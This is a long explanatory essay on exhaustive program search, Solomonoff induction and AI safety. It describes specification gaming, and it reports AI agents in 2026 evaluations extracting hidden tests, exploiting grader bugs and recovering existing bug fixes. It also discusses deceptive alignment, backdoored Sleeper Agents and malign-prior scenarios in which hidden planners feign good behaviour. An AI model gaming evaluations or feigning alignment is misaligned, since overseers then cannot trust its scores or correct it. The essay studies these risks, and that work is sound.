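Some researchers think that training an ordinary neural network is already a kind of program search. They think deep learning succeeds because training tends to find short programs that explain the data, which are the programs Solomonoff induction gives the most weight. In *Deep Learning is cheap Solomonoff induction?*, Lucius outlines an argument that fitting a large, flexible function by gradient descent is a "cheap bargain bin approximation" of Solomonoff induction, provided the function can act roughly like a universal computer with limited resources. He admits that the derivation needs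 additional assumptions and a lot of hand-waving.

The connection is more direct if we choose the training data ourselves. In 2024 Jordi Grau-Moya and colleagues at Google DeepMind ran random programs on a universal machine and trained neural networks to predict the outputs. Apart from the limits on how long the programs can run, Solomonoff's predictor is the best possible one for such data. Larger networks made better predictions, and some of what they learned carried over to other kinds of sequences.

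These experiments suggest that a network can learn to approximate a limited version of Solomonoff induction when its training data come from random programs. Ordinary networks train on text or photographs, so the experiments don't show whether those networks learn the same strategy.

For ordinary training, some of the best evidence comes from looking inside small networks. Neel Nanda and colleagues studied one that learned addition modulo 113, where the answer is the remainder after dividing the sum by 113. The network trained on about 30 percent of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. It first memorised the training pairs and failed on the others. Much later, it began to get the others right as well.

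By then, the network represented each number as an angle on a circle. It added two numbers by combining their angles and chose the answer whose angle matched the result. A table of the training answers would take about 26,000 bits, whereas the rule is very short. Training penalised large weights, which helps explain why the network moved from memorising to the general method.

Larger networks also seem to favour general rules when the data allow it. In 2017 Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues reported that a network that learns to classify real photographs can also memorise random labels. It therefore has enough room for a lookup table, yet when the labels are real it learns something that works on new photographs. We would expect this from a preference for short programs, but other preferences could produce it too.

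The stronger claim lacks direct support in most cases. Researchers have seldom explained a whole network as clearly as the one that adds numbers, and they can usually account for only a small part of what a large network does. This may be because the methods for studying networks are still poor.

It is also unclear what counts as "the program" in a network. Two networks can give the same answers while one looks them up in a table and the other computes them with a rule, so the answers alone don't determine the program. The weights can also change gradually from one network's to the other's, with no obvious point at which the program changes. Without a definition, we can't measure the program's length or check whether training tends to produce shorter ones.

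Even a definition would not explain how small adjustments find short programs without an exponential search. One possibility is that useful programs consist of parts that are useful on their own, so training can build them gradually. In vision networks, for example, early layers detect edges, and later layers combine these into shapes and then objects.

Parity tasks don't have useful parts of this kind, and networks trained by gradient descent fail on them even though a very short program gives all the right answers. Solomonoff induction would learn such a rule from relatively few examples. So gradient descent approximates Solomonoff induction at most on tasks where partial solutions already improve the score.

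Sterkenburg's objection also applies here, because almost any computable method counts as an approximation of Solomonoff induction for some choice of universal machine and limits. It is easier to defend the more modest claim that training often finds fairly simple solutions, which people can sometimes recognise as algorithms. Nobody has shown that it finds the simplest ones.

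## When the best-scoring program defeats the purpose of the score

Evolution, gradient descent and language models test only a small part of the search space, so they can miss both good programs and programs that get a high score in a way nobody intended. Exhaustive search runs every program within the caps, including any that exploit a flaw in the scorer, and gives those programs whatever score the flaw allows.

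In the small language with instructions A, S, D and J, one scoring mistake can make a program that never answers win. Suppose the test code counts each program's wrong answers on the inputs 1 and 3, but the programmer forgets to count a run that exceeds the time cap as a wrong answer. J runs forever on both inputs, so it gives no wrong answers and gets a perfect score. AD, which calculates the intended 2x + 2, also gets a perfect score, but it is four bits long and J is only two. A search for the shortest program with a perfect score therefore returns J.

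### Flaws in the metric, the data and the test code

A metric is flawed if it rewards something other than what its designer wants, even when the code calculates it correctly. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune et al., 2018) collects 32 first-hand accounts of evolutionary searches that surprised the people running them. In one, Karl Sims wanted simulated creatures to learn to move around, and scored them by their average speed over ten simulated seconds. The search produced tall, rigid creatures that scored well by falling over. In another, a lens system scored twice as well as designs that earlier researchers had thought were probably optimal. It met every formal requirement, but one of its lenses was more than 20 metres thick.

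A similar flaw affected GenProg, a system that repairs faulty programs by evolving changes to them. Researchers gave it a faulty sorting program and tests that checked whether the output was in order. GenProg made the program return an empty list, which passed the tests because an empty list counts as sorted.

The data can be flawed even if the metric is right. In an experiment by Ellefsen, Mouret and Clune, neural networks were supposed to learn from experience which objects were food and which were poison. Food and poison always alternated, and networks evolved that ignored the objects and ate every other one. Presenting the objects in random order solved the problem.

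The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on AI safety, describes a similar case from 2002, when Bird and Layzell tried to evolve an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regularly repeating signal. One of the evolved circuits didn't use the board's capacitors, which are essential to oscillators that people design. Its tracks worked as a radio receiver, and it amplified a signal from a nearby computer, so it could score as well as an oscillator while that computer was in range.

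Bugs in the test code are a separate problem, because they can give a program a high score it would not get if the metric were calculated correctly. In another GenProg experiment, the tests compared each program's output with correct answers stored in text files. One program deleted the files, and the test code then gave perfect scores to that program and all the others. An exhaustive search that keeps the first program to reach the top score would return the one that deleted the files, unless an earlier program had already reached a perfect score.

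In February 2025, the Japanese company Sakana AI announced a system that combined language models with evolutionary search to speed up code for graphics processors. Sakana reported that some programs ran 10 to 100 times faster. Outside programmers couldn't reproduce some of these results, and Sakana then acknowledged that the system had found a flaw in how the evaluation code handled memory, which let some programs avoid the check for correct answers.

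Lehman and colleagues chose their cases from 90 submissions because they were striking, so the collection doesn't show how often such cases occur. But they point out that exploiting a loophole is often simpler than doing the task. Returning an empty list, for example, takes less code than sorting. Preferring short programs helps against lookup tables, but it favours such exploits.

### How strongly a search selects

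Exhaustive search is an extreme version of best-of-n sampling, which draws n candidates at random and keeps the one with the highest score. If one candidate in a trillion exploits a flaw in the score, the best of 1,000 has at most a one in a billion chance of being an exploit. With 2^100 draws, or about 1.3 × 10^30, the sample almost certainly contains many exploits.

The usual measure of how strongly such a procedure selects is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the distribution of its outputs and that of single random draws. For each output, we take the natural logarithm of its new probability divided by its old one, and then average over the new distribution. The result is in nats, and zero means that nothing has changed. For best-of-n sampling it can be calculated as follows:

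1. Rank all outputs by score on a scale from 0 to 1, so that a single draw is equally likely to fall anywhere on the scale.
2. The best of n draws is below u only if all n are, which has probability u^n. Its probability density at u is therefore n × u^(n−1), compared with 1 for a single draw.
3. The average of ln(n × u^(n−1)) is ln n plus n − 1 times the average of ln u. For the best of n draws, ln u averages −1/n.

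The divergence is therefore ln n − (n − 1)/n. This is 5.9 nats for n = 1,000, 10.0 for n = 60,000 and 68.3 for n = 2^100.

*Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proves that this formula, which many papers treated as exact, is only an upper limit. If there are just two possible outputs, equally likely, and one scores higher, the divergence can't exceed ln 2, or 0.69 nats, even with 2^100 draws. The formula is nearly exact when every output is so rare that the same one seldom turns up twice among the n draws.

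An exhaustive search through N equally likely programs always returns the same one, so its divergence is ln N. For all programs of exactly 100 bits, that is 69.3 nats. This is at least one nat more than 2^100 random draws can achieve, because random draws repeat some programs and miss about 37 percent of them. A high divergence isn't bad in itself, because with a perfect scorer all of the selection would favor better programs.

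### When more search lowers the true score

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured what happens when an imperfect scorer is used to select answers. AI companies train chatbots partly with a reward model, a neural network that learns from people's choices between pairs of answers and scores new ones. Collecting enough human choices for a careful measurement is expensive, so the researchers replaced people with a reward model with 6 billion weights and treated its scores as the true ones. Smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion weights, learned from up to 90,000 of its choices, and their scores served as the proxy. A language model wrote n answers to each prompt, and the researchers kept the one with the highest proxy score.

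As n increased, the true score first rose and then fell. If d is the square root of the divergence, the results fit

gain in true score = d × (α − βd)

where α and β depend on the reward model. The gain is highest at d = α/2β and returns to zero at twice that value, which is four times the divergence. So if the true score peaked at the best of 32 answers (2.5 nats), the best of 60,000 (10 nats) would be no better than a random answer. Gao and colleagues chose the formula using values of n up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to 60,000.

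They also trained the language model by reinforcement learning, which adjusts its weights to raise the proxy score. The true score again rose and then fell, but it followed the formula d × (α − β ln d), and both the rise and the fall took much more divergence. They therefore warn against using divergence to compare different methods. The 69.3 nats of a program search can't simply be put into a formula fitted to a chatbot's answers.

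Random errors in the proxy are not enough to explain the fall. Suppose the proxy score is the true score plus independent noise, and both follow bell curves of equal width. An answer whose proxy score is 4 points above average then has a true score 2 points above average, on average. Searching harder therefore still raises the true score on average, but only by half as much as the proxy score. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to answers unlike those the reward model was trained on. For example, longer answers may be better in the training data, so the reward model learns to give them higher scores, and a hard search then finds answers that are far too long.

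Larger reward models had a lower β, and more training data also reduced the problem. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the reward models did little better than chance. The experiment leaves out any difference between what people choose and what they want, because a reward model stood in for the people. It also doesn't cover deliberate manipulation of the scorer, which Gao and colleagues thought their models were too weak to attempt.

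Removing the separate reward model doesn't solve the problem. Some methods train a language model directly on people's choices, and *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov et al., 2024) reports that the formula for reinforcement learning fits these methods too, with GPT-4 judging quality.

### How much search the data can support

More recent work relates the peak to the amount of data behind the scorer. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, consider a search with a divergence of at most K nats, guided by M comparisons between pairs of answers. If the quality of each answer is an independent draw from a bell curve with standard deviation σ, they prove that

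gain in true score ≤ σ × √(2 × min(K, ln(1 + 2pM)))

where p is the fraction of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. Once K is above roughly ln(pM), a stronger search can't raise this limit, and in practice it may lower the true score. Even with p = 1, 300,000 comparisons support only about 13 nats. Supporting the best of 2^100 would take about 2 × 10^29 comparisons.

In the experiments, a reward model with 70 billion weights provided the true scores, and the number of comparisons, M, ranged from 600 to 300,000. The highest true score grew very slowly as M increased. For the smallest proxy model, a straight line in √(ln M) accounted for 99.2 percent of the variation, compared with 57.1 percent for a straight line in M. A straight line in ln M accounted for 99.0 percent, so the result is better evidence for slow growth than for the exact formula.

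Under the far more encouraging Occam bound, about 7,300 labelled examples are enough to ensure, with 95 percent probability, that every program of up to 100 bits that fits them all has an error below 1 percent. This many are enough because each labelled picture tests every program in the search. In Aouad and colleagues' model, a comparison gives information about the quality of only the two answers compared. Real reward models learn things that also apply to other answers, so the amount of data they need probably lies between these figures.

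### Cheating in evaluations in 2026

AI agents, language models that carry out multi-step tasks on a computer, now regularly find flaws in scorers that professionals built. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes 50% of the time. The estimate depended mainly on how METR treated cheating, which it defines as exploiting bugs in the evaluation or using strategies that the task forbids.

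| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | more than 270 hours | outside the range METR considers reliable |

In one task, the model's intermediate submissions contained code that revealed information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often in this model than in any other public model it had tested with the same setup. It doesn't consider any of the three estimates robust, and notes that the wording of prompts and instructions can affect how often a model cheats.

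Newer studies still find the problem, but their rates vary widely. *CheatBench* (2026) gives agents opportunities to cheat in ten categories of task and concludes that the leading models are still highly prone to do so. *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (2026) examines five sets of tasks and finds that exploitation generally increased from one model release to the next, up to the release of GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1. These rates depend on how many loopholes each task offers, and the researchers did not give every model the same access to the internet and to earlier versions of the code.

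That access can make a large difference to an agent's score. *Coding or Cheating?* (2026) describes earlier reports about SWE-bench, a benchmark in which agents try to fix real software bugs. Some agents searched a project's stored history and found the later version in which programmers had fixed the bug. The software company Cursor reported that one leading model got most of its successful solutions by recovering an existing fix. The model's score dropped substantially when Cursor blocked access to the history and the web.

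By contrast, *OWE-Bench* (2026) found exploit attempts in only 38 of 2,912 trials, or 1.3 percent, across 14 models. Tampering with the grader never raised a score, because the grader used its own clean copy of the code. Eight other attempts earned some reward, but removing that reward lowered no model's average by more than 0.13 points.

GPT-5.6 Sol also tried and failed to recover hidden answers in that benchmark by guessing the secret seeds used to generate them. The owner of the magic laptop couldn't rely on such secrets, because if a seed and its generator fit within the length cap, one of the programs searched contains both and reproduces the hidden answers.

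The rates also depend on who decides what counts as cheating. *Incident-Arena* (2026) uses a language model to help rate each run's suspiciousness from 0 to 1, and counts a rating of at least 0.3 as an attempt and at least 0.85 as an exploit. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (2026) criticises the common practice of having language models inspect an agent's reasoning afterwards, and calls for more reliable measurements. None of these agents tries every possible program, so they probably find only some of the flaws that an exhaustive search would.

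### Where a better scorer is enough

For some tasks, writing a better scorer solves this problem. A full specification of sorting requires the output to be in order and to contain exactly the same items as the input, which rules out the empty list. If the search accepts only programs with a formal proof that they meet this specification for every input, a program can't succeed by exploiting accidental patterns in a set of examples. The same approach works for factoring numbers and multiplying matrices. The proof checker could still contain a bug, and a search through all short proofs would find any bug that a short proof can exploit. Running accepted proofs through a second, independently written checker would make such a bug much less likely to matter.

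Even when a game's rules are exact, a program can defeat the purpose of the score if the score also depends on something outside those rules. In 1997, students at the University of Texas at Austin entered programs in a five-in-a-row tic-tac-toe tournament on an infinite board. One evolved player won many games by making its first move extremely far away. Its opponents enlarged their stored boards to include the distant square, ran out of memory and crashed. The moves were legal, but a crash counted as a loss, so the results also depended on the computers' memory limits.

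Testing an image classifier on held-out photographs rules out lookup tables and gives a good estimate of its accuracy on new pictures from the same source. But held-out tests don't reveal a flaw that the test data share with the training data. For example, networks that alternated between eating and not eating would have passed any test in which food and poison alternated. Testing Bird and Layzell's circuit on a simulated board wouldn't have helped either, as MIRI points out, because nobody would have thought to simulate radio reception.

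MIRI uses an imaginary box to describe the tasks that brute force can solve. The box displays a picture and questions about it, then scores the answers. If nothing can break the box, we know how to write a program that becomes very good at answering, given enough computing power. If the program can act on the box, the highest-scoring plan is probably to open the box and make it always report the maximum score. OWE-Bench's separate grader is a practical version of the unbreakable box. But separating the grader protects only the scoring process, and a program can still exploit a metric that rewards the wrong thing.

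For some goals, there is no known way to compute a score. MIRI's example is a computer the size of Jupiter that has to make as much diamond as possible. Nobody knows how to write a program that calculates how much diamond an arbitrary model of the world contains, so no amount of computing power would be enough.

People can also repair a scorer after each bad result. This eventually worked with GenProg, but it went less well when William Punch and a group of physicists searched for low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms. The search put all the atoms at the same point, the physicists corrected their model, and the next search broke a different law of physics. They then ended the collaboration. Running another search is easy on the magic laptop, but each repair requires someone to notice that the winner is wrong. That is much harder with a program nobody can understand than with a lens 20 metres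 thick, and they may notice too late if the program is already controlling something important.

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) argues that repairs can't solve the problem for very capable agents in complex environments. In its example, an agent that runs a power grid's software has to reduce the number of outages. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety limits that trigger them and then alters the simulator that tests its code. The designer could forbid both actions, but there are too many other possible failures to list in advance.

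They prove a lower limit on the information about the designer's preferences that a safe objective must contain:

information ≥ D/a

Here a is the highest chance that a capable agent could bring about any one particular outcome. D is a divergence between the level of performance the designer considers safe and the level that results from optimising an unrelated goal. If these levels are 0.5 and one in a million, D is about 9 bits. With a at one in a billion, the objective would have to contain 9 billion bits, or about 1.1 gigabytes. If a were one in 10^18, the objective would need a billion times as many bits.

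Nobody has measured a for a real task, so the theorem doesn't show that the requirement can't be met in practice. The theorem also assumes that the values of different outcomes are independent, so learning that one blackout is bad gives no information about the next. Marklund and colleagues extend it to groups of outcomes with the same value and argue that the requirement would still be enormous, but they leave more realistic kinds of generalisation to future work. They also prove that, under a mild condition, even very little information about the designer's preferences can make an agent more useful than one that acts without any, provided it optimises only weakly. This fits the rising part of the curves that Gao and colleagues measured, but the proof doesn't determine how much optimisation is safe for a particular task.

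## When the best program is itself a planner

Even a scorer that judges every training example correctly doesn't determine what the winning program will do with other inputs. This matters most when the winner is a learned planner, a program that itself searches for actions that serve a goal. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk et al., 2019) calls such a program a mesa-optimizer and examines when a search is likely to return one.

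Under their definition, whether a program is a planner depends on how it works inside. A planner goes through possible actions or plans and picks those that score high on a test stored in the program, and that test is its goal. A chess program that compares future positions is a planner, but a typical program for labelling photographs is not. A bottle cap isn't one either, because although it keeps water in a bottle, its designer did all the searching.

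### Why the shortest program may be a planner

Hubinger and colleagues use a maze as an example. One program could list every turn on the way to the exit, while another could contain a general method for finding a path through any maze. If the maze is long enough, the list takes more bits than the method. A search for the shortest program might then return a general maze solver, even if the training data contain only one maze.

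Suppose there are 1,000 mazes, the path through each passes 100 junctions, and the correct turn at each junction is equally likely to be left or right. Listing the turns takes 100,000 bits. A program that finds paths might take 2,000 bits, and it could solve another 1,000 mazes without getting any longer.

Hubinger and colleagues also give a simple model of how the variety of a task matters. They measure optimization in bits, where one bit halves the set of remaining candidates. The outer search has P bits to spend on a task with N kinds of situation, each of which needs a different response. Building a planner that contributes x bits in every situation costs f(x) bits, and the outer search divides the rest among the N situations. Each situation then gets

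(P − f(x))/N + x

bits in total, and the outer search picks the x that makes this largest. For example, let P be 10,000 and f(x) be x².

| Kinds of situation (N) | Best x | Bits per situation | Bits per situation without a planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 1,002.5 | 1,000 |
| 100 | 50 | 125 | 100 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 100 | 10 |

With ten kinds of situation, a planner hardly helps. With 1,000, the outer search does best to spend everything on the planner.

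Hubinger and colleagues call this a toy model, but it fits exhaustive search quite well. Picking one program from all those up to X bits long supplies about X bits of optimization, so the length cap takes the place of P. With a cap of 10,000 bits, no program can list 100,000 bits of turns, so a program that solves all the mazes has to work out most of the turns from the mazes. With a cap of 100 megabytes, the list fits easily and gets the same perfect score as the planner. A preference for short programs would then favour the planner, and so would a test on new mazes, where the list is useless.

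Gradient descent may never reach even a very good planner, because much of a planning algorithm may have to be in place before any of it improves the score. Exhaustive search tries the finished planner directly. Hubinger and colleagues consider it more plausible that a planner would come from a search for the shortest source code than from realistic training methods.

Some tasks give a planner little advantage. Simple rules are enough for perfect play in tic-tac-toe, and planning has no obvious use in telling beagles from bicycles. Planning is more useful for predicting what people will do, because people plan. A program that can work out their plans already contains much of what it needs to make its own.

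### The same score with a different goal

In another example from Hubinger and colleagues, an agent is trained to find the door in mazes where every door is red, so reaching a door and reaching something red earn the same score. In a new maze with a blue door and a red object that isn't a door, a planner whose goal is to reach something red plans a good route to the object instead of the door.

A search for the shortest program can even favour the wrong goal. Suppose the path-finding routine takes 2,000 bits, a test for red takes 20 and a test for doors takes 200. The planner that looks for red is 180 bits shorter than the one that looks for doors, so the search returns it. In Solomonoff's average, it would have 2^180 times the weight of the door-seeking planner. Hubinger and colleagues expect that in most cases several wrong goals will be simpler than the intended one, because so many goals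 fit the same data.

One maze with a blue door would separate these two goals, but others are harder to separate. Suppose pressing a button always turns on a lamp ten seconds later, nothing else turns it on, and the score depends only on the lamp. A planner that maximises button presses then behaves exactly like one that maximises lamplight, so they can't be distinguished by scoring their behaviour in this environment.

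The Occam bound applies to planners too. If a 2,000-bit planner solves 100,000 training mazes, then with 95 percent confidence it fails on at most 1.4 percent of new mazes from the same source, whatever its goal. The bound no longer holds if the source changes, for example because someone paints the doors. It also counts all failures equally, though a wrong label on a photograph may do little harm and a planner with the wrong goal can carry out a long series of effective actions that nobody wanted.

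### Whether the smallest circuit can be hostile

In the maze, the planner's goal and the score coincide by accident. Hubinger and colleagues are more worried about a planner whose goal has nothing to do with the task. It may calculate that people will use only a high-scoring program, and that being used would help it achieve its goal. Its best plan is then to answer correctly during the search and pursue the goal afterwards. Hubinger and colleagues call this deceptive alignment.

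In 2018 the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano asked in *Open question* whether selecting for efficient computation would rule out such programs. He was fairly convinced that they are a real problem for Solomonoff induction, and thought the cause was "too much compute". He asked specifically whether the smallest Boolean circuit that solves a problem can be a "daemon", a planner that does well at the task to serve some other goal. A circuit's size limits how much it can compute, because it uses each gate once per input.

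Christiano suspected that the smallest circuit for a task would not contain a hostile planner, or daemon. Such a planner has to work out whether to answer correctly, and during the search it always concludes that it should. Replacing this reasoning with a fixed "yes" gives a smaller circuit that does the task equally well and can never decide to answer incorrectly. He had no proof, partly because nobody has an exact definition of a daemon. A circuit's parts can also be so entangled, or even encrypted, that no efficient procedure could find the reasoning to remove.

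The question only makes sense for tasks that don't already contain a planner. For example, if the task is to simulate any given Turing machine for a certain number of steps, and the input is a machine that simulates a person, even the smallest circuit for the task has to simulate that person.

Wei Dai raised a harder case in the comments. Suppose we want the smallest circuit that reproduces as successfully as humans did in their original environment. It might pursue tasty food and friendship directly, because working out their value for reproduction takes extra gates. It would then keep pursuing them where they no longer help it reproduce. Christiano agreed, and limited his argument to planners for which a good score is only a means to something else. He thought misplaced subgoals like these were much more likely, but easier to address by testing programs in a wider range of situations.

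Evan Hubinger answered the question about hostile planners in *Are minimal circuits deceptive?* (2019). His construction has five steps:

1. Take a large set of learning tasks, such as classifying an image according to a given set of training data.
2. Assume that the smallest circuit with a certain average score on these tasks uses machine learning. It searches for a good model and then runs it.
3. Assume that on at least one of the tasks, this inner search finds a deceptive model.
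4. Combine the tasks into one, which starts by drawing one of the original tasks at random and then follows that task's rules and rewards.
5. Every circuit has the same average score on the combined task as on the original set. The smallest circuit for the combined task is therefore the one from step 2, and it sometimes runs a deceptive model.

Minimising the outer circuit guarantees nothing about the models it finds, because the quickest search may return a model that isn't the fastest to run.

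Step 5 follows almost directly from the way step 4 combines the tasks, so the argument depends on the two assumptions. One commenter noted that the proof never uses the meaning of "deceptive" and would work for any other property. Another doubted step 2, because if minimising a circuit removes unnecessary reasoning, it should also remove the inner search and keep only the results. Hubinger answered that storing results takes more gates with every task. For example, if a learning procedure takes a billion gates and each stored result takes a million, learning takes fewer gates once there are more than 1,000 tasks. The commenter accepted that a table would eventually be too large, but still expected a combination of good heuristics to beat learning.

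Christiano later called Hubinger's argument "a reasonably convincing negative answer". He added that the search for small circuits may not be the cause, since the deception comes from the inner search. If there is a safe way to search, the remaining problem is to make the winning program search that way too.

### Why limits on length and running time pull apart

In the task with 1,000 mazes, suppose the list of turns takes 1,000 steps per maze and the planner takes a million. A time cap of 100,000 steps excludes the planner. But choosing the program with the lowest Kt, which is its length plus the base-2 logarithm of its running time, still strongly favours the planner. Its Kt is about 2,020, compared with about 100,010 for the list, and the planner would still win if it took 2^90,000 steps. The speed prior also favours the planner.

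A penalty on running time may make planners less common, but it can also make the remaining ones more likely to have a substitute goal that takes less computation to pursue than the intended one. Hubinger and colleagues give the example of a child whose only goal is to spread its genes. This child would have to work out that stubbing a toe slightly lowers its chances of reproducing twenty years later, whereas a child that wants to avoid pain doesn't need that calculation.

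A deceptive planner needs extra computation to work out whether the search is over. In a 2022 talk, *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, Hubinger argued that deceptive alignment is the default outcome of training. *Distillation of how likely is deceptive alignment* summarizes his argument and describes deceptive models as simpler than honest ones but slower. It rejects limits on computation as a remedy because the resulting models would perform too poorly to compete. The magic laptop removes the usual reason for limiting running time, so its owner might set Y very high and admit slow planners that a practical search would exclude.

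### Counting deceptive programs

*Scheming AIs* (Carlsmith, 2023) sets out a common argument for expecting training to produce a deceptive model. A model that seeks a high score as a means to something else can have almost any goal, while a model that gets a high score without deception needs a fairly specific one. More deceptive models than honest ones therefore get high scores, so training should select a deceptive one, other things being equal.

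In *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, Belrose and Pope (2024) show that similar reasoning leads to a false conclusion about ordinary learning. They describe a network trained on 992 examples of adding four-digit numbers. There are 100 million possible pairs of numbers and 19,999 possible sums, so about 10^430,096,561 functions fit the examples perfectly. Almost all of these functions are wrong on nearly all the remaining pairs, yet the network learned to add. They think the mistake is treating every possibility as equally likely. They put the chance that scheming arises spontaneously in future AI systems at perhaps 0.1 percent or less.

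*Counting arguments in AI safety* (2026) adds that a count depends on how we describe the possibilities. Its example is Bertrand's paradox, which concerns the probability that a random chord of a circle is longer than the side of an inscribed equilateral triangle. That probability is 1/3 if we pick the chord's endpoints at random, 1/2 if we pick a point along a radius, and 1/4 if we pick the chord's midpoint.

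One reply is to count programs instead of functions. A program that memorises the 992 sums must contain about 14,200 bits of answers, whatever it does with other pairs, while a program that adds might take 500 bits. Under the universal prior, the program that adds therefore has about 2^13,700 times the weight of the one that memorises. Including every possible table makes little difference, because only about one table in 2^14,200 gets all 992 sums right. If we count programs, then, we should expect the search to find one that adds.

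The same calculation for planners could favor either honesty or deception. Suppose an honest planner and a deceptive one share the same planning routine. The honest planner needs h more bits to state the intended goal. The deceptive planner needs k more bits to work out which answers earn a high score and why that would help, and then nearly any goal will do. If random bits fill the place for the goal, the deceptive planners together have about 2^(h−k) times the weight of the honest one. If h = 200, deception is overwhelmingly more likely when k = 50, and honesty is overwhelmingly more likely when k = 300.

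Steven Byrnes, replying to Belrose and Pope, similarly calls counting and simplicity two sides of the same coin. He points out that a deceptive planner can answer every training question correctly whatever its goal, so it doesn't need to store the answers as a memorising program does. But it still needs to find out what the right answers are. In an exhaustive search, each program receives only the inputs and never its score. If the planner has to store the rule for right answers, and this takes as many bits as stating the intended goal, then k is greater than h and the honest planner wins. The count favours deception only if a short program can work out the rule by computation. (It might do this by simulating a world with agents in it.)

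### How much of the criticism applies to exhaustive search

Much of Belrose and Pope's case against the worry about scheming concerns gradient descent. They argue that deep networks behave like collections of shallower ones, which makes long chains of reasoning about deception hard to implement, and that networks favour functions whose outputs change little when their inputs change. Neither point applies to a search that tries every program. Belrose and Pope also trace the worry to Christiano's ideas about Solomonoff induction and reply that neural networks look nothing like it. However, an exhaustive search for short programs does resemble Solomonoff induction.

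Bertrand's paradox is also less of a problem here, since the search specifies both its list of programs and its rule for choosing among them. The choice of programming language still matters, because h would be only a few bits if the language had a single instruction for the intended goal.

Their doubts about inner goals do carry over. They imagine a hospital system that generates many operating plans and picks the one that a classifier rates least likely to lead to a malpractice lawsuit. Because the classifier learned only from ordinary plans, generating more plans might lead the system to pick one that cleans the operating room forever and never operates, rather than a scheme to blackmail the hospital. A planner with a crude inner test may therefore be useless rather than hostile. This is less reassuring about exhaustive search, which also tries planners with exact inner tests.

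Unlimited computing also makes a very thorough test possible. Christiano's *Aligning a toy model of optimization* considers a magic box that quickly finds the string of bits that scores highest on a given test. Someone who could recognise bad behaviour could use the box to look for an input on which the winning program behaves badly, and reject the program if the box found one. A program that receives nothing except its input can't distinguish a test from real use if the input is identical. This counters one commenter's objection that a deceptive program might behave well whenever someone tests it. Recognising bad behaviour is harder, because it requires a reliable way to score harm.

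### Planning and hidden goals in trained networks

Some trained networks plan. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Thomas Bush and colleagues studied a network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets, and that had no built-in planning algorithm. They found internal signals that represented where the network would later move and push boxes, and changing these signals changed its moves in the expected way.

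Also in 2025, researchers at the AI company Anthropic examined how its language model Claude 3.5 Haiku writes rhyming couplets. Before starting the second line, the model already represented possible rhymes, such as "rabbit" for "grab it". When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", the model wrote a line with a different ending. The model was planning a few words ahead, which isn't evidence of a lasting goal.

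In most experiments on hidden goals, researchers plant the goal themselves. Evan Hubinger places *Sleeper Agents* in this line of research in a 2024 AXRP podcast interview, *Evan Hubinger on Model Organisms of Misalignment*. He and his colleagues trained language models to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not reliably remove this behaviour. The experiment shows that deceptive behaviour can survive training once it exists, but not that training would produce it without researchers planting it.

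In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic published a test of whether people could detect a language model's hidden objective. They trained the model to exploit known errors in reward models and asked four teams to find out what was wrong with it. Three teams had access to the model's weights and training data, and all three found the objective. The fourth team could only query the model and did not find it.

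Wrong goals can also arise by accident. A comment on Belrose and Pope's essay describes a 2023 experiment in which Lauro Langosco and colleagues trained an agent on a video game with a coin always at the right-hand end of the level. The agent learned to go right instead of collecting the coin. Moving the coin in a few percent of the training games corrected this, even though many strange goals would also have fitted those games. Neither this behaviour nor the cheating that METR observed in GPT-5.6 Sol in 2026 shows whether an agent has an explicit goal inside it.

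These experiments all study neural networks trained by gradient descent, not exhaustive search. The programs that exhaustive search can reach on real computers are probably too short, in any ordinary programming language, to contain a planner with a hidden goal.

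## Whether agents inside simulated worlds could steer the result

A deceptive planner may lose its advantage in length if its program has to store a rule for the right answers. In 2016 Paul Christiano described a program that stores neither such a rule nor a goal, in a blog post called *What does the universal prior actually look like?* The program contains only the laws and starting state of a simple world, and agents who evolve in that world do the rest. Mark Xu (2020), in *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*, gives a longer version of this malign prior argument:

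1. Very short programs can simulate whole worlds. One example is the Game of Life, a grid of cells that are each alive or dead. A cell's next state depends only on its present state and on how many of its eight neighbours are alive, yet the patterns can become very complicated.
2. In some of these worlds agents evolve, and over a long time they gain control of their surroundings.
3. The program takes its output from some part of the world, such as the state of one cell at regular intervals.
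4. The agents discover that their physics is simple. They conclude that someone elsewhere who makes predictions with short programs may be using the output of their world.
5. They work out what data that person has, and reproduce them in the places a short program would be likely to read. Their program then fits the data.
6. When the person faces a decision that matters to the agents, they alter the next prediction.

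Xu's example of such a decision is which program to write and run next. A false prediction could persuade people to run a program that serves the agents, or even creates them in the user's world.

A program that simulates a world with agents in it can be right N times and then wrong without containing the number N. The agents choose when to switch, and their choice follows from the world's laws and starting state. If a programmer wrote the switch into the code instead, the program would have to contain N, which would make it longer than a program that is always right.

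### Comparing the programs in bits

Suppose the data come from a camera. The intended program simulates our universe and reads off the camera's signal. This program, whose length is D bits, has to specify the laws and starting state of our universe, the camera's position in space and time, and a way to turn the state of the sensor into bits. Picking out one cubic centimetre of the observable universe takes about 288 bits, and one second since the Big Bang takes about 59. Nobody knows how long the other parts are, so this example assumes that D is 1,000.

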